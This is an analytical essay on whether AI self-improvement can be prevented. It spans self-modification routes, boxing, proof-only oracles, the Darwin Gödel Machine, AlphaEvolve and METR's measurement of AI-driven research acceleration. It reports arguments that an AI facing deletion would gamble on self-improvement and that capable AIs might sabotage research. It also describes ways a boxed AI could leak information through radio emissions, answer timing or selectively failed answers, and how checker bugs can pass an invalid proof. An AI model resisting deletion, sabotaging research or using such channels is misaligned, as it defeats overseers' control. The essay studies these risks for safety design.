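Forbidding questions about AI would not be enough. Another commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined a farmer who asks how to harvest grain more efficiently and receives the specifications and software for a robot. Forbidding answers that involve computers would prevent the system from helping with a growing share of problems. Limiting it to yes-or-no answers is more effective, because a single answer can hardly contain the design of an AI, although a long series of them could.

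| Route | Knowledge it needs | Affordance it needs | Motive it needs | Restrictions that close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing its own code or weights | How its program works, unless it tries changes at random | Write access and a way to restart | A goal that better code would serve, or an instruction | Affordances: read-only code and weights. Limits on resources hinder random changes |
| Storing learned methods | Only its own subject | Memory that lasts from one task to the next | None beyond doing the task | Affordances: clearing the memory. Limits on memory slow it down |
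| Building a tool or successor | Programming, and AI for a successor | A way to run new programs | A goal or an instruction, though a broad search might produce one by accident | Affordances: no way to run new programs. Limits on resources hinder simulation |
| Giving people designs or advice | Something useful about AI | An output that people read | None in the system, since people supply it | Domain restriction, if it excludes everything useful for AI. A very narrow output also helps |

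Limits on affordances contribute most to closing these routes. Restricting goals helps prevent deliberate self-editing and deliberate building, as long as nobody asks for either. Restricting the domain, the usual meaning of "narrow" AI, reliably closes a route only if the domain excludes AI and the mathematics behind it. Read-only code and a sealed machine could prevent a theory generator from rewriting itself, but limiting its knowledge to mathematics would contribute little.

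### Lacking the means and lacking the motive

A later commenter under *Dreams of Friendliness* compared a toaster, which makes toast because it can't do anything else, with a general problem solver that might do only one thing because its goals hold it to that. The commenter pointed out that the two can look the same from outside. A system with no means of changing itself remains unable to do so whatever anyone asks of it, but if it has the means and no motive, its safety depends on nothing ever giving it a motive.

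Yudkowsky argues in his post that a hard question can give an AI a motive to modify itself. He says that even an AI that just answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, though people who propose such an AI often say it would need none. When you tell someone the time, you don't notice wanting anything, but you rely on a watch you once bought and on skills you learned as a child. In the same way, a goal of answering questions leads to subgoals of finding efficient strategies, acquiring information and improving the AI's own code.

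Vladimir, another commenter, thought that even Shane's predictor would have a reason to acquire more computing power, because its goal was accurate belief. Shane answered that the predictor runs its algorithm and halts, and doesn't want anything.

Shane has the better argument about a program that, like Cyc, follows fixed steps and stops. Yudkowsky's argument applies to a system that plans its own inquiries. If a proof would take a thousand years on its current machine, such a system might consider getting a faster machine as well as finding a shorter proof, because both lead to an answer. A theory generator that chose its own calculations would be closer to this planner than to Shane's predictor.

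### Limits on modelling minds

Vladimir later guessed that the dangerous systems might differ from the harmless ones in having a picture of the world that includes the computer they run on. Such a system may become invasive because it treats the hardware outside its box as one more place to do the same computation. Shane found this plausible.

If it is right, designers might prevent the problem by limiting what a system can model. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, describes "behaviorist genies", which would understand the material world extremely well but model human minds only in very limited ways, if at all. Some versions extend the limit to other AIs and to the system itself. An AI that could model neither people nor itself would struggle to manipulate people or plan its own improvement.

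Barring an AI from modeling minds is a very severe restriction. Such an AI will find it hard to work out what people mean by an instruction, and nobody knows how to define a set of models that is useful without being dangerous. Supporters of the idea treat it as tentative and expect most other safety problems to remain. Turchin warns that a self-improving system that couldn't model humans or understand their goals might prefer a world without them.

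The limit also doesn't block self-modification through saved strategies, which don't require a self-model, or prevent people from using the system's results to build something better. It conflicts with the original purpose of proving theorems about Friendliness.

### The known-algorithm agent

Yudkowsky describes a less severe restriction in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*. A powerful AI would be built from algorithms that people understand and would not modify itself extensively. Its power might come from a very large cluster of computers, and people would constantly monitor its processes and the problems it was working on.

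Such an agent would make several problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, which concerns whether a system that can change itself will keep its present goals and ways of thinking. Another is identifying which parts of the AI's picture of the world its goals refer to, because engineers would not have to start again after each redesign. Limiting dangerous abilities would also be easier in a system that stayed roughly as they had built it. However, the agent would lack whatever capability self-improvement could have added. Nobody knows how much that is, so nobody knows whether such an agent could become powerful before less cautious projects did.

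An AI may find ways to improve itself even if its designers intend it not to. People can't rewire their brains, but they were dissatisfied with how they did arithmetic, so they built calculators, though nothing in the world they started with resembled one. Arbital warns that an AI might do the same if the way it thinks differs greatly from the way it would prefer to think. Supervisors would then have to watch for this constantly and might miss some cases. Designers would still need to study reflective stability, if only to keep that difference small.

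Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the page that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design. Researchers already use powerful software to develop AI, he argued, and the tools will get better until human involvement no longer helps, whether or not any program edits itself. He thought the real danger was that AI systems would become very good at designing AI but much worse at helping people control it.

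Christiano argued that if the agent started designing new AIs of its own accord, people would already have lost control of it, so the new AIs would hardly make things worse. He could see the distinction mattering only if progress were extremely fast. A cautious project might then stop every outside competitor but still produce one internally, which could overpower the project before anyone noticed.

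Yudkowsky agreed that this was the kind of scenario that worried him. He considered aligning an AI harder than making it powerful, and expected that AI systems that create other AI algorithms would not help with alignment at all. Eurisko had managed some self-improvement, but Lenat had to handle every problem of control himself. Yudkowsky added that training a neural network might count as the network "improving itself", but it doesn't change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. He wanted to avoid improvement that made the system's inner workings very hard to understand.

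Christiano was not convinced. He wrote that researchers can test directly whether an AI has become more capable, but may have to ask a person whether it is under control. That might give humans a comparative advantage in alignment, but it doesn't mean AI would be no help. If people can control one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's should not make control much harder.

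Yudkowsky's criterion, whether people still understand the system, is more useful than whether its code has changed. But today's neural networks only partly meet it, because their developers understand the training algorithm well and know much less about what it has produced. A theory generator built from such a network would use known algorithms, but it would also contain unknown theories about how to find theories, even if it never changed its own weights.

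### Improvement without a self-modifying agent

Drexler takes a view close to Christiano's and argues that AI can improve AI without any self-modifying agent. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the builder need not change. Developers can collect data from many copies of a system, use a separate service to produce an upgrade, then test and release it.

The same holds for AI research as a whole. Improving training algorithms, devising tests, searching for better network designs and designing chips are different tasks, and none requires competence at everything. As AI takes over more of them, progress could become very fast without any single system improving itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, a pool of systems that together can do almost anything, including developing new services. The pool could produce a self-transforming agent, but it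 would work without one.

He also thinks that strong optimisation would keep the parts narrow, because a component optimised for one bounded task should have no spare capacity for anything else, such as planning world domination. Developers could limit each component's size, what information it receives and what it remembers without understanding its inner workings.

Drexler gives strong reasons to think that a system can be useful without being able to modify itself. His argument is less reassuring about self-improvement in the wider sense, which includes building successors. In the LessWrong debate, someone imagined a system A that improves B, which improves C, which improves A, so that the group improves itself although no member does. Drexler's pool of services is a large version of such a group, and he wants it to improve.

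Drexler acknowledges that services that can build any kind of AI could also build a self-modifying agent, and he expects that someone will do so unless others actively prevent it. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. He hopes that by then very capable services would help people to control such agents.

### Whether a capable AI would have reason to improve itself

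The usual argument about motive is that an AI with almost any goal would improve itself if it could, because greater ability helps with almost anything. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws the opposite conclusion from the same premises. People fear more capable AI because it may have different goals from theirs and be better at achieving them, and Salib argues that an AI considering a more capable version of itself has the same reason for caution.

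Salib argues that copying the goal into the new version may not solve this, because an AI often learns a goal that differs from the one its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which it could do only with keys. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

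An AI rewarded in training for making paper clips might instead learn to value bending metal. Suppose it gives the same training to a more capable successor, which discovers that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor does better on the training measure, but it fails by the first AI's goal and is a powerful rival for metal. The first AI can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

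Whether an AI would act on this worry depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Salib considers all six orders and thinks AIs will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and learn to align their successors last. Most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that followed this order would hold off on improving itself beyond roughly human level until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it too.

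Readers on LessWrong objected that an AI that has learned to align a successor with its own goals may still have goals that are terrible for people, so the protection ends just when the AI becomes most capable. They also argued that a simple goal might be easier to preserve, in which case the delay would be longest for AIs with complex, humane values. Another reader doubted this, since aligning a system with 1,000 wishes might not be much harder than aligning it with 100.

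Others pointed to improvements that pose little risk to an AI's goals, such as faster processors, narrow tools, or temporary copies that the AI deletes after a task. An AI might also find improvements that it could prove safe by its own standards, although a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes such proofs difficult. One reader suggested making small changes and keeping backups. Salib, posting as petersalib, replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to go back. He accepted that some improvements carry less risk, but expected them to add less capability.

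An inequality that Turchin gives for an AI that aims to take over the world helps to show when caution would win. The AI would leave itself alone if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is its chance of success as it is, p₂ is its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is the chance that it gets through the process without destroying itself. One can count a change of goals as a kind of destruction. Suppose that p₂ is 0.5 and p₃ is only 0.1. An AI with a 20% chance of success as it is should not take the risk, but one with a 1% chance, perhaps because its owners are about to delete it, should. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is already doing well, and weak for one under threat.

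The AI's preferences may not matter much. Another reader said that if AIs become able to improve themselves, their makers will have them do it, and developers already use current models to help build the next ones. Salib suggests that capable AIs might resist, even by sabotaging research. But he says in a footnote that people might build narrow systems with no awareness of having goals and use them to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but leaves it out of his argument, which concerns AIs that act on their own goals. A theory generator without goals would be such a system, and would have no reason to refuse.

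## What systems that improve code or AI have shown

Narrow tools that help people improve AI, which Salib discusses only in a footnote, already exist in some form. Programmers have built agents that rewrite their own code, and AI companies use their models to help train the next ones. These systems offer some evidence on whether self-improvement requires general ability or only skill at a few tasks.

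### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system breeds coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then has four steps:

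1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

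After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. During the search, when the agents attempted only 50 of the Polyglot tasks, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Some of that difference is probably luck, since the highest of many scores on a short test tends to be too high. The SWE-bench figure also comes from a subset of the tasks, so it may be slightly too high as well.

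A competent engineer might have made these changes. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a single piece of text, and to try a task several times and let another model choose the best attempt. Most of the benefit carried over to new conditions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the search had not used, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. Evolving on Polyglot produced a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

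To test whether the agents were also getting better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. That version improved early and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. A version without an archive, which always built on its latest working agent, also did worse than the full system, because one bad edit held back everything after it. Two of the edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent temporarily lowered the score.

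The system could change only the program around the language model, not the model itself, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the self-editing. It also could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, or anything on the computer outside its sandbox. The researchers imagine a later version that rewrites its own training script and trains a new model, but they left this out because of the computing it would take. Even without that training, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

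This is self-modification by the strictest definition, and the task of editing a Python program to make it better at editing Python programs is very narrow. But every edit drew on what the frozen model had learned from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a system with one kind of task can improve itself at that task, but leaves open whether a system with only one kind of knowledge could do the same.

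Later designs leave fewer parts fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it makes modifications, and has improved in more than one domain. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two other systems. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task rather than between rounds. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade (the agent and its descendants) to estimate how much modifying it further will achieve. This addresses a weakness in the original, which assumed that an agent with a better benchmark score would also be better at improving itself, even though an agent that programs well might produce descendants that perform poorly.

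### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, runs a similar search on problems that people give it. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates automatically. Google's Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program tests the results, and the system keeps promising versions to edit further. If nobody can write the scoring program, AlphaEvolve can't work on the problem. It is therefore quite close to the "complicated calculator" in the original comment.

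*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists faster methods for multiplying matrices and improvements to production chip circuits among AlphaEvolve's results. Much of the work of training a neural network is matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 announcement that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller pieces. This made one routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%, which implies that the routine had taken up roughly a twentieth of that time. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

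A saving of 1% is useful to a company that trains very large models, but it is far from runaway self-improvement. It also doesn't repeat by itself, because engineers have to choose the next problem, write its scoring program, check the answer and install it. Still, a system that could only search for high-scoring programs helped to speed up the training of the models it runs on, without needing to change their weights. The route to self-modification here was a design that the system produced and people used.

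For a theory generator, the type of problem is more worrying than the size of the gain. Finding the best way to divide up a matrix multiplication is a problem in algebra and computer hardware, so a system could solve it even if its training data contained nothing about AI.

Small gains like this one can add up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute this largely to many incremental changes and less to a few breakthroughs. Many of those changes presumably have a measurable effect on speed or accuracy, so a system like AlphaEvolve can search for them.

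### The speed of research at Anthropic

Training a frontier model involves far more than one routine, so measurements of whole laboratories are more important. The most detailed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a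 single score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But from the private version of the same report, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator.

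Some readers have found other patterns in the public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that it depends on unreleased models. With only the released models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models called Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

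A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, disputes the cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. The rate for Anthropic's models also doubled, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was late to use the same training method on a large scale. The best models overall are not improving at four times the original rate, as they should be if coding agents had added a second acceleration on top of the first.

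The timing fits this explanation well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. METR's claim about the present relies on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see, so the public evidence is stronger for the speed-up than for its cause.

If AI did cause the doubling, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In her model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally,

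rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

and tripling the rate with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Doubling it takes four times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, starts from the amount of code and gets a lower number. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic produced about eight times as much code per researcher as it had before coding agents. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time, a formula like Cotra's gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research. This figure is for an earlier period and assumes that AI helps only with code, and others at METR disagree with it. The gap between 2.8 and 10 suggests that people know little about the productivity of individual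 researchers.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

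By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company's own laboratory. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

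The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could make releases come sooner without changing the long-run trend in capability, which would reconcile part of his remark with the October report. But he also credited it with capability gains, so either something changed within weeks or the two accounts use different standards for a major effect.

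OpenAI has published figures on the daily cost of coding agents for its median researcher, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces in a chart. The cost was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise at the end came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

The spending presumably helped the researchers, but the chart doesn't measure how much faster their research went. At Google, AI wrote most of the code while the capability index stayed on trend, which is a reason not to guess the speedup from spending. METR and Google both looked at capability itself, so their results are easier to compare. The results may differ because the companies differ, or because Google's index and Anthropic's respond to different things.

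### Narrow work and broad knowledge

Most of the improvement in these cases came from programming and optimisation. The Darwin Gödel Machine got better at editing code, AlphaEvolve made a calculation faster, and coding agents are the best-documented form of help at the laboratories. None of this work requires skill in medicine, law or persuasion. Skill at a few technical tasks therefore seems to matter more for self-improvement than breadth. A system restricted to those tasks might be among the more dangerous ones to leave running in a self-improvement loop.

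All these systems do narrow tasks using general language models, which have broad knowledge. Nobody has tested whether the systems would keep improving without that breadth, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. One could run the Darwin Gödel Machine on a model trained only on code and mathematics, and compare its improvement over time with that of the original.

Breadth could also matter more for the parts of research that AI has not yet taken over. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers. Choosing which experiment to run is less clear-cut and may depend on analogies from other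 fields.

Anthropic once tried to separate AI research from other programming. Willison reports that in June 2026 the company made its model Claude Fable 5 less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing chips for machine learning. Users would not have been able to tell when this happened. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but backed away from it after researchers objected. The small percentage suggests that a developer can identify openly AI-related requests without disturbing much other work, though a request to speed up a matrix multiplication may not look AI-related.

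### The missing pieces in a theory generator

A pure theory generator, which only proposes hypotheses, would lack several things that made these improvements possible. The Darwin Gödel Machine had permission to write to its own code and an instruction to do so. AlphaEvolve runs inside a loop that executes every candidate program and feeds the scores back. At the laboratories, people and agents run experiments on very large computers. The builders of a theory generator therefore can't infer from the Darwin Gödel Machine that their system would start to rewrite itself. These cases also don't show whether a system would seek improvement unprompted, because people set improvement as the task in each one.

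AlphaEvolve is the closest comparison, but engineers had to apply its improvement to Gemini. Even this comparison is loose for a system that generates physical theories, because no program can score a new theory in seconds.

Theorem proving is different in this respect, because a proof checker lets a prover's owners automatically count how many theorems it proves in an hour. If they also gave the prover write access to its own search program, they could run it in a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

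## A system that outputs only checkable proofs

The checker that makes theorem proving easy to score also lets people rely on a proof without trusting whatever found it. The strictest form of the proposal uses this to limit an AI's output to one bit. People write a theorem in a formal language and give it to an AI on a sealed machine. The AI looks for a proof and sends what it finds to a proof checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The checker then deletes the proof, so people see only the 1 or 0.

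Such an AI would have very few ways to manipulate anyone. If the checker works, it outputs 1 only for theorems that follow from the axioms. The AI can't attach a message to that result, so it can only choose whether to submit a proof.

### How a proof checker works

In a formal proof, every step goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. That usually means far too many steps to check by hand, so computers do it. Here is a very short example:

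1. n is divisible by 4. (assumption)
2. If n is divisible by 4, then n is even. (already proved)
3. n is even. (from lines 1 and 2)

The third line uses the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". To check it, a program confirms that line 2 has the form "if A then B", that its first part matches line 1 exactly, and that its second part matches line 3. The program only compares text, so it needs no definition of a number. If line 3 read "n is prime", the match would fail, however persuasive the AI's explanation was.

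Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, checks proofs with a small core program called the kernel. Lean also includes a lot of software that helps people find proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel should reject any bad proof it produces. A new proof can build on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that have already passed the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2025), points out that users who don't trust the kernel can export a proof and run it through someone else's checker or write their own.

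### Yudkowsky's provability oracle

Yudkowsky reaches the one-bit design through a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a standard set of axioms for mathematics.) Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do harm. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and he worries that the AI could produce radio signals through the currents in its chips. She hides its hardware from it and tells it nothing about humans, and he replies that it could deduce a lot from its own code. When she limits it to a few bits, he points out that the timing of an answer also carries information.

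Alice then suggests using those few bits to ask which of two policies would do more to protect the world from dangerous AI. Bob objects that an AI with the wrong goals could use its answers to steer the world towards a hostile successor. Finally, she proposes that the AI only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier would output 0 or 1, and thermite would then destroy it. Bob agrees that this might work.

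But Bob thinks the machine would be useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof, he asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. He says its researchers rarely have an exact theorem that only needs a proof. If they had always had Alice's machine, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, he says, but theirs would be ahead by perhaps a month, because most of their work is thinking up theorems.

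Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems as well. For example, the AI might describe a tiling agent, which can build successors that keep its goals. Bob worries that the AI would hide a trick in the framework, so that an agent built on it might give in to blackmail, or to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else. Even if the theorem were true and its proof valid, the harm would come later, when people built an AI the way the theorem describes.

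Whether the safe version is useless, as Bob complains, depends on the field. Alignment theorists may rarely have a theorem ready to prove, but software engineers often do, so a one-bit prover would be useful to them. For instance, they may want to prove that a program never writes outside its own memory. Whether Bob's worry about suggested theorems is justified also depends on how people use them. Mathematicians don't normally use new facts about prime numbers to build agents.

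No computer program can always tell whether a proof exists, although the word "oracle" can suggest a machine that does. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains why, using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Suppose a machine could always tell whether those axioms prove a statement. One could ask it whether they prove that a given program stops. If they do, the program stops, provided the axioms are true. If they don't, the program runs forever, because listing the steps of a program that stops gives a proof that it stops. The machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can do.

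A real prover must therefore sometimes fail, and a 0 means only that it didn't submit a valid proof. The theorem may be false or too hard, or the AI may be withholding a proof.

### Other problems whose answers are easy to check

The same arrangement works for any question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, lets a computer quickly confirm a yes answer. A proof is a certificate for a theorem, and a circuit design can be a certificate that some circuit meets a specification.

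People can extract a full design by asking an AI a series of yes-or-no questions, even though a single one-bit answer tells them only that a design exists. Suppose the AI confirms that some microscopic machine is possible. People can then find the length of the shortest valid design by asking whether there is one under a million bits, then under half a million, and so on. Next they ask whether a valid design of that length begins with 0. If not, it begins with 1. They then ask about the second bit and continue to the end.

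This produces the alphabetically first of the shortest valid designs. The specification alone determines which design that is, so the AI can't influence the choice. A design of 100,000 bits would take a little over 100,000 questions.

The method also needs reliable "no" answers, and a certificate can't supply those. To show that no valid design begins with 0, the AI would have to rule out every candidate. Interactive proofs can solve this. Suppose a colour-blind person has two socks, and a friend says they differ in colour. The colour-blind person hides the socks, secretly decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. If the socks differ, the friend can always tell whether they were swapped. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1/2ᵏ. After 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million.

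Such exchanges are extremely powerful. Computer scientists have proved that

IP = PSPACE

where IP is the class of problems that a fast, randomised checker can settle by questioning a powerful prover it doesn't trust, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the "no" answers that the extraction method needs. It is not clear how much extra work answering the checker's questions would mean for an AI. It might be too slow to be useful.

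The AI could also refuse to answer. If people respond to each failure by asking something else, an AI that chooses its failures can influence what they ask, and perhaps what they eventually build. They could switch to another AI when they suspect this, but they would have to know how hard the question was. They could also fix their questions in advance, but that would make it difficult to learn from the answers. This influence is crude, since the AI can stop people from extracting a design but can't substitute another. The AI could also signal through its speed, but waiting a fixed time before releasing any answer would prevent that.

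The larger difficulty is writing the specification. Factoring needs only one line, but for a microscopic machine, people would have to describe the relevant chemistry and everything the machine must not do. The method guarantees the shortest design that meets the specification, and that design can still be dangerous in ways the specification leaves out. If people asked for the shortest learning program that passes some test, they might get a dangerous one even though no AI had chosen it out of malice. They would also be using the system to improve AI, and narrowing its output was supposed to prevent it from doing that through designs and advice.

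### What a checked proof leaves open

A valid proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

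People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a safety specification requires every state the AI can reach to be harmless, but an error in the definitions makes no state count as reachable. The theorem is then true of any AI, and the checker outputs 1. Someone who read the proof might notice that it was suspiciously short. Discarding the proof protects people from whatever the AI might have put in it, but also removes one of the best ways to notice a bad specification.

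A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot an error in a simple formal statement by reading it. Other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines in an AI-written library. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those definitions carefully. Any theorem about Friendliness would probably depend on definitions that are similarly hard to check, and if an AI wrote them, it could influence the result without changing the proof.

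The checker can also be wrong. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, that both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted. It was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), it exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did inspect that part, but Kumar used a week-old version that had a different bug.

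Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, saw this as a reason to doubt the value of a second checker. He knew of no case of one catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a security AI from OpenAI had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, all of which nanoda caught. A second checker therefore helps, but less against a prover that can look for bugs in both checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

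If people keep the proof, its file is another output of the system. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated Lean, he first put them in a sandbox, because such code could in theory delete his files. Exporting the proof as plain data avoids this risk, but the data still contains the proof's ideas, which are usually what mathematicians want most.

### The AI mathematics of 2026

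In 2026 AI did what Alice had asked. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an employee had told Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum proportion of the relevant points that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude.

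*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already added the formal statement to Mathlib, and experts had examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day volunteers had compiled Alpöge's code, confirmed with two independent tools that it proved exactly that statement, and run several checkers. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that, on a machine at MIT, the checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and a newer one in just over three.

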